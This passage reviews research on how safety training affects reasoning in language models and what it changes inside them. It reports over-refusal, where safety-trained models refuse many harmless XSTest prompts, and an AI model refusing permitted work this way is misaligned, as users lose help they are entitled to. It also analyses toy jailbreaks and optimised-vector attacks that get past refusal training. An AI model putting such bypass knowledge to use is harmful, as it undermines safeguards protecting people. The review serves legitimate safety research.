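Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *ThinkSafe*. They had each model write its own safety data, then deleted the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless requests. Training on the edited data instead of the complete data lowered average reasoning accuracy from 67.6% to 64.1% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and from 44.0% to 42.0% in Qwen3-0.6B. These losses are far smaller than the one Huang and colleagues found.

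### Safety data in another model's words

The other main explanation is that a different model wrote the training data. SFT raises the probability of every token in an example, including phrases the model would never have used. Training on another model's refusals therefore changes how the model writes as well as what it refuses. Huang and colleagues suspected this when SafeChain, a dataset written by a DeepSeek model, did so little damage to their DeepSeek model.

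Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea by having the model put the reasoning and refusals in its safety data into its own words, then training it on the result with ordinary SFT. A filter restored the original text wherever a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task.

The main experiments used s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered this to 18.5%, and training on the rewritten version lowered it to 48.7%. With R1-ACT, whose reasoning follows a fixed harm-assessment structure, the model scored 21.1% with the original data and 42.3% with the rewritten data. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, which has more carefully filtered reasoning based on safety policies (40.7% and 44.1%).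 In s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered the average from 68.4% to 47.0%, or to 60.1% after rewriting. Rewriting sometimes made the models less safe. The 32-billion-parameter model answered safely on 91.6% of prompts from WildJailbreak, a jailbreak benchmark, after training on the original data, but on only 82.0% after training on the rewritten data.

Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600. When they kept the total at 600 and raised the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include the run with 600 original examples, but its scores differ by about 13 points, so single runs are evidently noisy. The trend is still large enough to take seriously.

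This is only partial evidence that unfamiliar wording causes the loss, because the measure of "distribution shift" in these experiments compares the trained model's answers to MATH500 problems with the original model's answers. It therefore measures how much the output changed, not how unfamiliar the training data were. Xie and colleagues attribute the low overlap to stock safety phrases that the trained models repeat. If so, some of the responses to mathematics problems were refusals, which would score badly on both similarity and accuracy. Their over-refusal test fits this reading. The original s1.1-7B answered every harmless prompt in XSTest, while the version trained on DirectRefusal answered about half. So part of the measured loss is probably over-refusal, and the model may still be able to do the mathematics.

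Rewriting DirectRefusal also replaces a single repeated sentence with varied and presumably longer reasoning, so the 30-point improvement on that dataset could come from the length, the variety or the familiar wording.

A model needs very little data to learn to refuse. Training s1.1-7B on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised its share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, but also cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered to 51.8%. Xie and colleagues infer that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has, which supports the redirection hypothesis. The result also implies that 1,000 examples over five epochs is far more training than refusal needs, and the extra training may cause much of the damage.

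Lee and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of wording. They took two models of similar size from different families, had each write safety data under the same instructions, and trained each on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on the other model's data, compared with half a point when trained on its own. But the other model was also weaker at reasoning, so Qwen may have learned some of its weaker reasoning along with its style.

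Even training text that a model wrote itself stays fixed during training, while the model's answers may change. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch is a second source of the tax. In its method, OPSA, the model writes a fresh answer at each training step. A frozen copy of the model, with a safety instruction added to its prompt, then computes its own probabilities for every token of that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Where the two already agree, almost nothing changes. In Qwen3-0.6B, they disagreed most within the first ten tokens, where the model begins to refuse or comply.

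Fu and colleagues compared three methods. All three used prompts from the same source and updated all the weights. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics, science and coding tests.

| Model | Before | SafeChain (another model's text) | ThinkSafe (own text, fixed) | OPSA (own text, fresh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7% | 39.1% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4% | 66.3% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
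| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

The average losses are 4.5, 3.5 and 0.4 points, in the order the explanation predicts. Two of the five models did better on another model's text than on their own fixed text, Qwen3-8B by one point and R1-Distill-1.5B by about two. R1-Distill-1.5B may have done so because the other model also came from DeepSeek. In the Qwen family, size mattered at least as much as method. SafeChain lowered the smallest model's score by 12.7 points but did not lower the largest model's.

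OPSA raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 2.5 points, but the whole gain came from two coding tests, with a rise of more than ten points on one of them. The model's scores on GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA all fell slightly, so the higher average is weak evidence that this safety training improved reasoning.

### How much the training changes the weights

The same safety data can lower a model's reasoning ability a lot or very little, depending on the training method. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal. Updating all the weights made the models safe but lowered their reasoning scores, as Huang and colleagues had found. A rank-one LoRA update made them about as safe and left most reasoning scores close to the original, with slight drops in some cases,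 such as the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME. The LoRA runs lasted ten epochs and the full runs five, so shorter training doesn't explain LoRA's smaller losses.

Two of the studies above also suggest that safety training harms reasoning less when the weights can change less. Lee et al. and Fu et al. both trained Qwen3-0.6B on safety data that it had written itself. Its GSM8K score fell by 0.2 points with LoRA and by 9.3 points when all the weights could change. Huang et al. and Xie et al., who report the biggest losses, also used a learning rate five times as high as Fu et al. did, so each training step could move the weights further.

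This is a problem for any explanation based only on the data. Training on DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's score by 31 points in the original experiment, but in the LoRA runs by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-4B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-8B gained 1.9. Those two models still refused 32.0% and 37.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so a model can become badly over-cautious while keeping its mathematical ability.

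Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory of why small updates help. In a simplified linear model, giving LoRA a higher rank than the safety task needs damages the existing skill, and the damage is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{excess rank}}{\text{number of dimensions the existing skill uses}}.$$

If reasoning uses many dimensions and refusal only a few, a rank-one update should barely harm reasoning. The theory also predicts less protection for skills that use few dimensions. Consistent with this, LoRA lost its advantage when an ordinary instruction-tuned model received the same safety training.

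Finding no loss in reasoning ability means little if the model hasn't become safer. When Xie and colleagues trained a model on the unmodified DirectRefusal data using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that keeps the original weights in compressed form, reasoning was 58.0%, slightly above the starting point, but the share of safe answers stayed at 38.3%. Because the model barely learned to refuse, this run can't show that refusal training leaves reasoning intact.

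### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning should avoid some of these problems, because the model learns from answers it generates during training, and training usually penalizes it for drifting from its starting point. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using STAR-1 for both. SFT largely preserved the AIME score but lowered the GPQA score. Reinforcement learning raised both safety and the AIME score, though the AIME test had only 30 problems, so a slight rise could be luck.

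Lee and colleagues tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In Qwen3-0.6B, it raised reasoning accuracy from 45.0% to 45.7% and lowered the average of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate from 48.2% to 37.0%. SFT on the model's own text took about a seventh of the time and lowered that average further, to 29.7%, but left reasoning accuracy at 44.0%.

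Sun and colleagues' baselines are less favourable to reinforcement learning. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with two standard algorithms, GRPO and PPO, and a single reward for safe answers. Average capability fell from 65.5% to 61.8% with GRPO and 62.1% with PPO. SFT on STAR-1 gave almost the same result, 61.5%, so training a model on its own answers doesn't by itself preserve its capability. In the 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO did clearly better, losing 0.9 points where SFT lost 4.7.

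SAVeR² extends this recipe with separate grader scores for assessing the request's safety in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content, matching the answer to the reasoning, and offering useful advice. During the same training, the model also practises mathematics, coding and other checkable tasks, and a gradient projection removes the part of each safety update that would work against reasoning. The average capability score rose by 1.5 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell by 0.7 in the 7-billion one and rose by 0.5 in the 14-billion one. Safety improved greatly, with the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of safe answers to WildJailbreak prompts rising from 53.2% to 98.4%.

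Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. But they compare the model before safety training with a finished model that has also had extra training in mathematics and coding. A fair baseline would be a copy with the same extra training and no safety training. Without that baseline, one can't tell whether the safety training left reasoning ability intact or reduced it and the extra training made up the loss.

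One of their own ablations suggests that safety training reduced reasoning ability and that the added reasoning data offset some of the loss. After safety training without that data, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH500, down from 92.8%, and 30.1% on LiveCodeBench, down from 39.8%. These drops are probably closer to the effect of this safety training by itself. With the reasoning data included, MATH500 recovered fully and LiveCodeBench recovered less than half of its loss. A developer may accept a loss that can be offset this way, but the results without the reasoning data are more informative about whether safety and reasoning interfere inside the model.

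### Mismatched baselines and larger models

Studies disagree partly because they report different scores for the same model before safety training. Lee and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B at 85.3% on GSM8K, while Fu and colleagues measured it at 95.5%. After training on SafeChain, the model scored 93.0% and 94.0%, respectively. SafeChain therefore appears to add 7.7 points in the first study and subtract 1.5 in the second, and nearly all of this disagreement comes from the scores before training.

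The six-point loss on LiveCodeBench in the 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model warrants similar caution. Zhang and colleagues got 33.1% when they tested the same starting model on the same 166 problems, while Sun and colleagues got 39.8%, a difference about as large as the loss.

Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, while Jia and colleagues allowed about 32,000. Before any safety training, the reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size scored 57.4%. The reasoning model was probably running out of tokens. Under a tight limit, safety training that makes a model's output longer would look like a loss of ability, and training that makes it shorter could look like a gain.

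Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Sun and colleagues also applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so this result is weak evidence of how the method affects performance on long mathematical or programming problems, where smaller models lost the most.

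Developers also train their models differently from the researchers in these experiments, who added a separate safety stage to a finished model. DeepSeek, in a description of R1 that Huang and colleagues quote, says a second round of reinforcement learning aims to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. As with Olmo 3, the change in scores across such a stage would combine the loss from safety training with the gains from everything else. Only a second run without the safety examples could separate them.

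## Comparing weights and activations before and after safety training

Test scores alone can't show whether safety and capability share parts of a model. If safety is a separate mechanism, the weight change from safety training (ΔW) should have a large effect on harmful requests and almost none on others. Jain and colleagues tested this, mostly on a very small model they trained from scratch. Training their own model gave them the checkpoint from just before safety training, which developers seldom release, and let them label requests as safe or unsafe themselves, since real requests don't come with clear labels.

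### A toy language in which harm depends on context

"Design a bomb" is an unsafe request, but "design a cycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not, so a request's safety depends on its task and concept together. Jain and colleagues built an artificial language with the same property. Each prompt combines operators, which stand for tasks such as "design", with an operand, which stands for a concept such as "bomb".

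Each prompt has an operand and two operators. The operand is a string of 15 to 25 tokens from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with sequences of other symbols, choosing at random among the applicable rules. Each operator is a single token that stands for a one-to-one substitution, as in a simple cipher. The correct answer is the operand after both substitutions. The researchers used four grammars during pretraining and gave the same operator a different meaning in each, so the model could not succeed by memorising one substitution per operator and ignoring the context.

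To define harm, they divided the symbols at the third level of the grammar into a mostly safe group and a mostly unsafe group. Of the ten operators in the safety training, two are safe with any text and two are unsafe with any text. The other six are safe with text from the first group and unsafe with text from the second, so the model usually has to consider the operator and the text together. The correct answer to an unsafe prompt is a repeated "null" token, which stands for a refusal.

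The model has about 3 million parameters, six layers and a residual stream of 192 dimensions. It learned the grammars and substitutions over 100,000 training steps and then had 10,000 steps of safety training. The researchers compared SFT, DPO and a form of unlearning, which is training meant to remove an ability. Write $\ell(y)$ for the model's loss on answer $y$, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. The unlearning method minimises

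$$\ell(y_w) - \gamma\,\ell(y_l),$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, as in DPO, and $\gamma$ is a small positive number. For an unsafe prompt, the preferred answer is the null tokens and the rejected one is the worked-out substitution. For a safe prompt it is the other way round.

Each method was run at two learning rates. All six models gave the null token at least 99.6% of the time on unsafe prompts and the correct answer at least 98.6% of the time on safe ones. The alignment tax on this task therefore can't have been more than 1.4 percentage points, so the toy model is well suited to finding a mechanism that leaves capability intact but poorly suited to explaining why some real models lose far more.

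### Safe and unsafe prompts move apart

The researchers first asked whether safety training changes where prompts land in activation space. For each layer they computed the mean activation over safe prompts, $\mu_S$, and the mean over unsafe prompts, $\mu_U$. They used activations from inside the MLP, just after its nonlinear function. For a prompt $x$ with activation $a(x)$, they then computed

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu_S \rVert .$$

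τ is a prompt's distance to the unsafe mean minus its distance to the safe mean. If the safe mean is at (0, 0), the unsafe mean is at (4, 0) and a prompt is at (1, 0), then τ is 3 − 1 = 2. τ is positive for prompts nearer the safe mean and negative for those nearer the unsafe mean.

After safety training, safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than SFT did. A higher learning rate also increased the separation.

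τ has a weakness as a measure of separation. It is a raw distance, so it grows if all the activations in a layer get longer, even when the clusters overlap as much as before. Jain and colleagues also ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into groups without seeing their labels, and in the later layers it largely recovered the division into safe and unsafe. They computed the Fisher criterion too, which divides the distance between clusters by the spread within them, and it rose with safety training. The separation is evidently real. That it is strongest in deep layers is less informative than it sounds, because each layer adds to what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. A small difference that starts early can grow all the way up.

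Safety training also stretched the unsafe cluster along one direction and left the shape of the safe cluster mostly unchanged. The researchers computed the singular values of each cluster's covariance matrix, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. In the last layer of the DPO model, the largest singular value made up about 62% of the total for unsafe prompts and only 12% for safe prompts.

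A likely reason is that the model no longer needs most of the information in an unsafe prompt. It has to work out a different answer for each safe prompt, but it answers every unsafe prompt with the same null token. Real models' refusals are also repetitive, but they vary more than this, so there is no reason to expect 62% in a commercial model. Finding out whether real models have a comparable refusal direction requires measuring it directly.

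### What the update does to each kind of input

To explain the clusters, Jain and colleagues looked at ΔW in the MLPs of the last two layers. Their explanation has one part about the outputs of ΔW and another about the inputs it responds to. Two small matrices are enough to show both:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

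The matrix before safety training, $W$, keeps the first coordinate of its input and discards the second. ΔW does the reverse. Let the safe input be (1, 0) and the unsafe input be (1, 1), so the first coordinate represents the content they share and the second marks harm.

| Input | Output of $W$ | Output of ΔW | Output of $W + \Delta W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
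| Unsafe, (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Before training, the layer gives the same output for both inputs, so later layers can't use that output to distinguish them. After training, the output for the safe input is unchanged, but the output for the unsafe input has a new component that $W$ could not have produced from any input. Later layers can use this component to trigger a refusal.

The output directions that $W$ cannot produce form its left null space, which here consists of the multiples of (0, 1). (The ordinary null space is a set of inputs.) Jain and colleagues took the main output directions of ΔW and measured the angle θ between each one and the set of outputs that $W$ can produce. The sine of θ is 0 if $W$ could already produce that direction and 1 if the direction is entirely new. In the safety-trained models, the sine was close to 1 for many directions.

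That number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because high values can arise by chance. The first MLP matrix in the toy model turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs fill at most 192 of 768 dimensions. A random direction would have about three quarters of its squared length outside those dimensions, which gives a sine of about 0.87. As a baseline, the researchers gave a copy of the model further ordinary instruction training without null tokens, and its update pointed into the left null space much less. They got a similar result for the second MLP matrix, which turns 768 numbers back into 192 and so would normally have little or no left null space. (It has one here because the researchers treat the weakest directions, which hold 1% of the total squared singular values, as zero.) The baseline and the result for the second matrix together make chance an unlikely explanation.

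New output directions still don't make an update specific to harm. Suppose training had instead produced

$$\Delta W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its outputs also lie along (0, 1), which $W$ can't produce. But it responds to the first coordinate, which both inputs share, so both outputs would be (1, 1) and the layer would again fail to distinguish the inputs.

To test which inputs ΔW responds to, the researchers took each of its main input directions $v_i$, with singular value $\sigma_i$, and computed $\sigma_i v_i^\top a$ for an input activation $a$ scaled to length one. This value measures how much that direction contributes to the output of ΔW. The leading directions contributed a large amount for unsafe prompts and close to zero for safe ones. The contrast was sharper for DPO than for SFT and grew gradually over the 10,000 steps.

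In this model, safety and capability are about as separate as the separation hypothesis could predict. The model presumably still uses the same mechanisms to process safe and unsafe prompts, and safety training added a small response to the result of that processing.

### Moving along the update

If ΔW contains the safety mechanism, adding more or less of it should make refusal stronger or weaker and leave safe behaviour alone. Jain and colleagues tested this by replacing the original weights with

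$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha\,\Delta W .$$

Setting α to 0 gives the model before safety training, and setting it to 1 gives the model after. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two models, and values above 1 extrapolate past the safety-trained model. In the two-by-two example, the safe input gives (1, 0) for every α, and the unsafe input gives (1, α).

The toy model behaved roughly this way for α up to 1.5, with the clusters moving steadily apart as α rose. For the SFT model, raising α past 1 made jailbreaks less successful with very little loss of accuracy on safe prompts. DPO and unlearning showed no similar improvement with so little loss. The update from one method could also help a model trained with another. For example, adding the unlearning update to the SFT model lowered its jailbreak success rate and preserved its accuracy on safe prompts.

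This is better evidence than the cluster plots because it involves changing the weights and observing the effect. But "safe behaviour" here means accuracy at substituting tokens. For a real model, Llama-2 7B, the researchers report only that the clusters moved apart as α rose from 0 to 1.5, which doesn't show whether the extrapolated Llama refused more or could still do mathematics.

In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. They took the change in weights from each SFT checkpoint to the finished DPO or RLHF model and added another 10% to 50% of it. Win rates on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, rose by as much as 10.1 points. The average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose slightly overall. So extending a preference-training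 update doesn't necessarily damage general ability.

However, the preference data used to train those models mostly rewarded good answers to ordinary requests, and the tests didn't measure refusal. Extrapolating an update also amplifies whatever else the model picked up in training, which Zheng and colleagues found could include a bias towards long answers. If an update had taught a model to refuse harmless questions, extrapolating it would presumably make the model refuse more of them.

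### Sensitivity and jailbreaks

Jain and colleagues also measured how strongly the whole model reacts to small changes in its input. Let $f(x)$ be the score that the model gives its top choice for the next token. The local sensitivity, or local Lipschitzness, at input $x$ is the length of the gradient,

$$\text{Lip}(x) = \lVert \nabla_x f(x) \rVert_2 .$$

High sensitivity means that a tiny change to the input can change the score a lot. Safety training lowered sensitivity for unsafe prompts, especially with DPO and unlearning, and raised it for safe prompts. The drop makes sense for a model that gives nearly the same answer to every unsafe prompt.

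The rise for safe prompts shows that the model as a whole processed them somewhat differently after safety training, even though accuracy on them stayed almost perfect and ΔW in the late MLPs barely responded to them. A capability test that only counts correct answers would miss this. The difference may not matter in practice, but it means that safety training had "no effect on safe inputs" only by some measurements.

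Lower sensitivity should make attacks harder, and it does for some. The researchers built toy versions of three jailbreaks. The first pairs a safe operator with an unsafe one, like asking for both the history of bombs and a bomb design. The second mixes safe and unsafe text. The third uses an operator that never appeared in safety training but means the same as one that did, like translating a harmful request into a language the safety data didn't cover. The table shows how accurately the models carried out the forbidden task after training at the higher learning rate.

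| Method | Mixed operators | Mixed text | Unfamiliar operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

DPO and unlearning gave real protection against mixed operators but almost none against the other two jailbreaks. Successful jailbreaks produced activations on which ΔW had little effect. In the two-by-two example, such a prompt might be (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1), which makes the layer's output nearly the same as for a safe prompt. The researchers analysed only the attacks that worked, so it is not very surprising that the model processed them like safe prompts. In another kind of attack, which appends specially optimised vectors to the prompt, the activations moved gradually towards the safe cluster as the attack got stronger.

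The table is also relevant to the redirection hypothesis. Even after training with a method meant to remove abilities, the model could answer 98.5% of prompts correctly when the operator was unfamiliar, so it had not forgotten the substitutions. But redirection was almost inevitable here, because most of the substitutions are also needed for safe prompts. The toy language has no equivalent of a fact that is useful only for causing harm, so it can't show whether safety training would erase such a fact.

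### From the toy model to Llama

In their slides, Jain and colleagues describe the controlled setting as a way to generate plausible hypotheses and say they verified some of their claims on Llama. They compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with the corresponding chat models. They wrote about 50 short prompts by hand, pairing "design" with "cycle" or "bomb", for example, and used GPT-4 to expand the set to 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts.

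Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat models. In Llama-2, the researchers confirmed that the base model had no such clusters. The clusters can't be explained by wording alone, because the base model was given the same prompts. The main activation directions also changed more for unsafe prompts than for safe ones between Llama-2 and its chat version, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

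The evidence from Llama's weights is weaker. In every layer of Llama-2, most of the output directions of ΔW lay largely in the left null space of the base weights. But the matrices that expand the residual stream in this model turn 4,096 numbers into 11,008, so even a random direction would lie largely in that null space, with a sine of about 0.79 relative to the column space of the base weights. The Llama check had no comparison with ordinary instruction training, which the toy experiment could use to rule out chance. The direct evidence that ΔW responds to unsafe inputs and ignores safe ones comes only from the toy model.

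The analysis has two limits. First, the detailed work on weights covers only MLPs in the last two layers, which the researchers chose because the clusters were clearest there. Attention heads or earlier layers might have produced much of the effect, and the clusters would look the same. Second, Meta never released the version of Llama-2 that had instruction tuning but no safety training, so ΔW includes the changes from both, as it would in any comparison with a base model. Zheng and colleagues had to choose other models instead of Llama-3, Gemma and Qwen because those developers had also withheld their SFT checkpoints.

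How much this matters depends on the part of the model under study. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their SFT and finished Instruct versions. To find where a model processes a fact, they ran the model on a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and copied in one internal state at a time from a run on a matching true statement. If copying a state moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that state carried the relevant knowledge. For Llama, the maps of these states in the base and later versions had correlations of about 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. The direction associated with refusal, by contrast, differed between the base and later versions.

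Those correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are. Du and colleagues set the lower half of the range to zero before comparing, which hides small changes, and individual positions still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that copying states from the base model into the later model usually worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Later training seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones. This fits the redirection hypothesis, but the comparison covers all training after pretraining, so it can't show whether safety training in particular left the facts in place.

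The better solution is for researchers to do the safety training themselves, starting from a checkpoint they already have. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) takes this approach because differences inside released models may reflect the order and sources of their training data more than how refusal works. It trains models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they lack the knowledge to answer. Teaching safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second substantially reduced general capability, while the opposite order preserved it and still taught both kinds of refusal. The effect of safety training on capability can therefore depend on what training comes before and after it. The main analysis uses the order that preserved capability, so it describes the favourable case.

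### A finer comparison with sparse autoencoders

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, also controlled the training, and used a different tool to compare activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The hope is that each direction, called a feature, stands for one recognisable thing, such as legal disclaimers or Python code, even where single neurons respond to several unrelated things. In its basic form, the autoencoder computes

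$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^\top c,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $c$ lists how active each feature is, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the other term penalises using many features at once. Chopra used Google's ready-made autoencoders for Gemma 3 1B, whose residual stream has 1,152 dimensions. The largest autoencoder dictionary has 262,144 features. These autoencoders use a variant of the formula in which a feature counts as active only if it passes a threshold.

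Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma on four kinds of data and kept the autoencoders fixed. The safety data were 2,000 harmful requests with refusals from WildJailbreak, and the other datasets were GSM8K, the logical reasoning set MultiNLI and a small set of tool-use examples. For three of the four, the table gives the cosine similarity between vectors from before and after training, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the raw activations and the second is for the features.

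| Training data | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (refusals) | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| MultiNLI (logic) | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |

The raw activations barely changed direction, but the features changed a lot. This can happen because raw similarity depends mostly on the largest components of the activations. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but if we remove the large component they share, the remainders (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a similarity of zero. So a similarity of 0.98 doesn't prove that safety training left a model's activations unchanged. The feature scores may overstate the change, since a feature near its threshold can switch on or off after a trivial change in the activations.

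Chopra claims that safety training concentrates its changes in early layers, unlike training on the other tasks. For layers 7 and 22, Chopra used SVD to find the main directions in which activations had moved, nudged the original activations along each one, and counted the features that switched on or off. Chopra treated directions that flipped unusually many features as outliers. For the safety data, Chopra listed 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The corresponding counts were 10 and 20 for GSM8K, 10 and 10 for MultiNLI, and 10 and 50 for tool use.

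These totals are less informative than they look. Chopra listed the ten most frequently flipped features for each outlier direction, so totals of 30 and 10 correspond to three outlier directions and one. The count of three may itself result from the selection rule. The analysis keeps just enough directions to explain 90% of the movement, and for the safety data at layer 7 the leading direction alone explained 89.3%, so few others can have been needed. An outlier had to score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If only three directions were kept, none could pass, because the highest possible score among three values is about 1.41. When none passes, the rule selects the top five directions, which in this case would be all three. If that happened, the early-layer pattern shows only that safety training moved activations at layer 7 mostly along one line.

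The similarity scores also don't support the idea that safety training's changes are concentrated in early layers. At layer 7, the features changed about as much after safety training as after mathematics training, and for both tasks they changed most at layer 22. Only two of the 30 flipped features at layer 7 had descriptions related to safety, and none of the ten at layer 22 did. The starting model had already been trained to refuse, so training on 2,000 more refusals may have changed it little. Chopra tested each copy only on held-out examples of its own training task, so the study didn't measure how far safety training changes the features that are active on a mathematics problem, which is the measurement most relevant to entanglement.

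Another sparse autoencoder study agrees better with Jain and colleagues' depth profile. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared features on safe and unsafe responses in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. The features for the two kinds of response barely separated in layers 0 to 6, began to diverge in layers 7 to 14, and separated almost completely in layers 15 to 23.

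They then used the features that differed most as the starting point for a LoRA update and varied the layers they targeted. Targeting layer 20 alone gave 96.2% safe answers, and targeting layer 5 alone gave 95.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary LoRA. Layer 5 worked almost as well as layer 20 even though safe and unsafe responses hardly differ there. Training can evidently create a difference at layers other than the one where it is easiest to see. To find out which parts of a model are necessary for refusal, an investigator has to change or remove them and observe the effect.

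## Tracing how preference training reduces toxic text

Toxic text, such as insults and obscenities, is convenient for testing explanations of what training did. Small base models produce plenty of it, a classifier can score it automatically, and researchers can reduce it with DPO alone, so the weight update contains no instruction tuning or mathematics practice. The models in these experiments continue a piece of text rather than refuse requests, and DPO makes the continuation more polite. Before DPO, for example, GPT-2 followed "Holy" with an obscenity, and afterwards it continued with "cow, this is a great book!"

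A 2024 study attributed the drop in toxic text to a small set of neurons. A second group, which included that study's lead author, later showed that those neurons account for only a small part of the drop.

### Finding toxic vectors with a probe

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, and Llama-2 7B. They start by writing the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

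$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream and $\phi$ is the layer's nonlinear function. The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and the neuron adds its value vector $v_i$, scaled by its activation $m_i$, to the stream.

To find neurons that promote toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a linear classifier, on a dataset of 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The researchers looked for the value vectors that point most closely in the direction given by the probe's weights, and checked which tokens each one makes more likely. The most toxic vectors in GPT-2 included one in layer 19 that promotes swear words and one in layer 12 that promotes "delusional",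 "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also intervened. They subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's state while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic text. Subtracting the probe direction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting the layer-19 vector lowered it to 0.305. These drops show that the direction influences the output. But the subtraction cancels toxicity along that direction no matter which neurons put it there, so the results give little evidence of how much the layer-19 neuron normally contributes.

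### What DPO changed

For DPO, Lee and colleagues built pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary one, and the rejected continuation was toxic text they produced by steering GPT-2 with the probe. This makes the experiment slightly circular, because they used the same probe to define the toxic vectors and to produce the rejected continuations.

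DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed its weights. Every weight matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version, and the toxic value vectors were practically unchanged, but their activations fell. A neuron's activation can fall while its own weights stay the same if earlier layers shift the residual stream. For example, a neuron with the key (1, 0) is active when the residual stream is (2, 3), because their dot product is 2. If earlier layers shift the stream by (−3, 0), the dot product becomes −1 and the neuron is nearly off.

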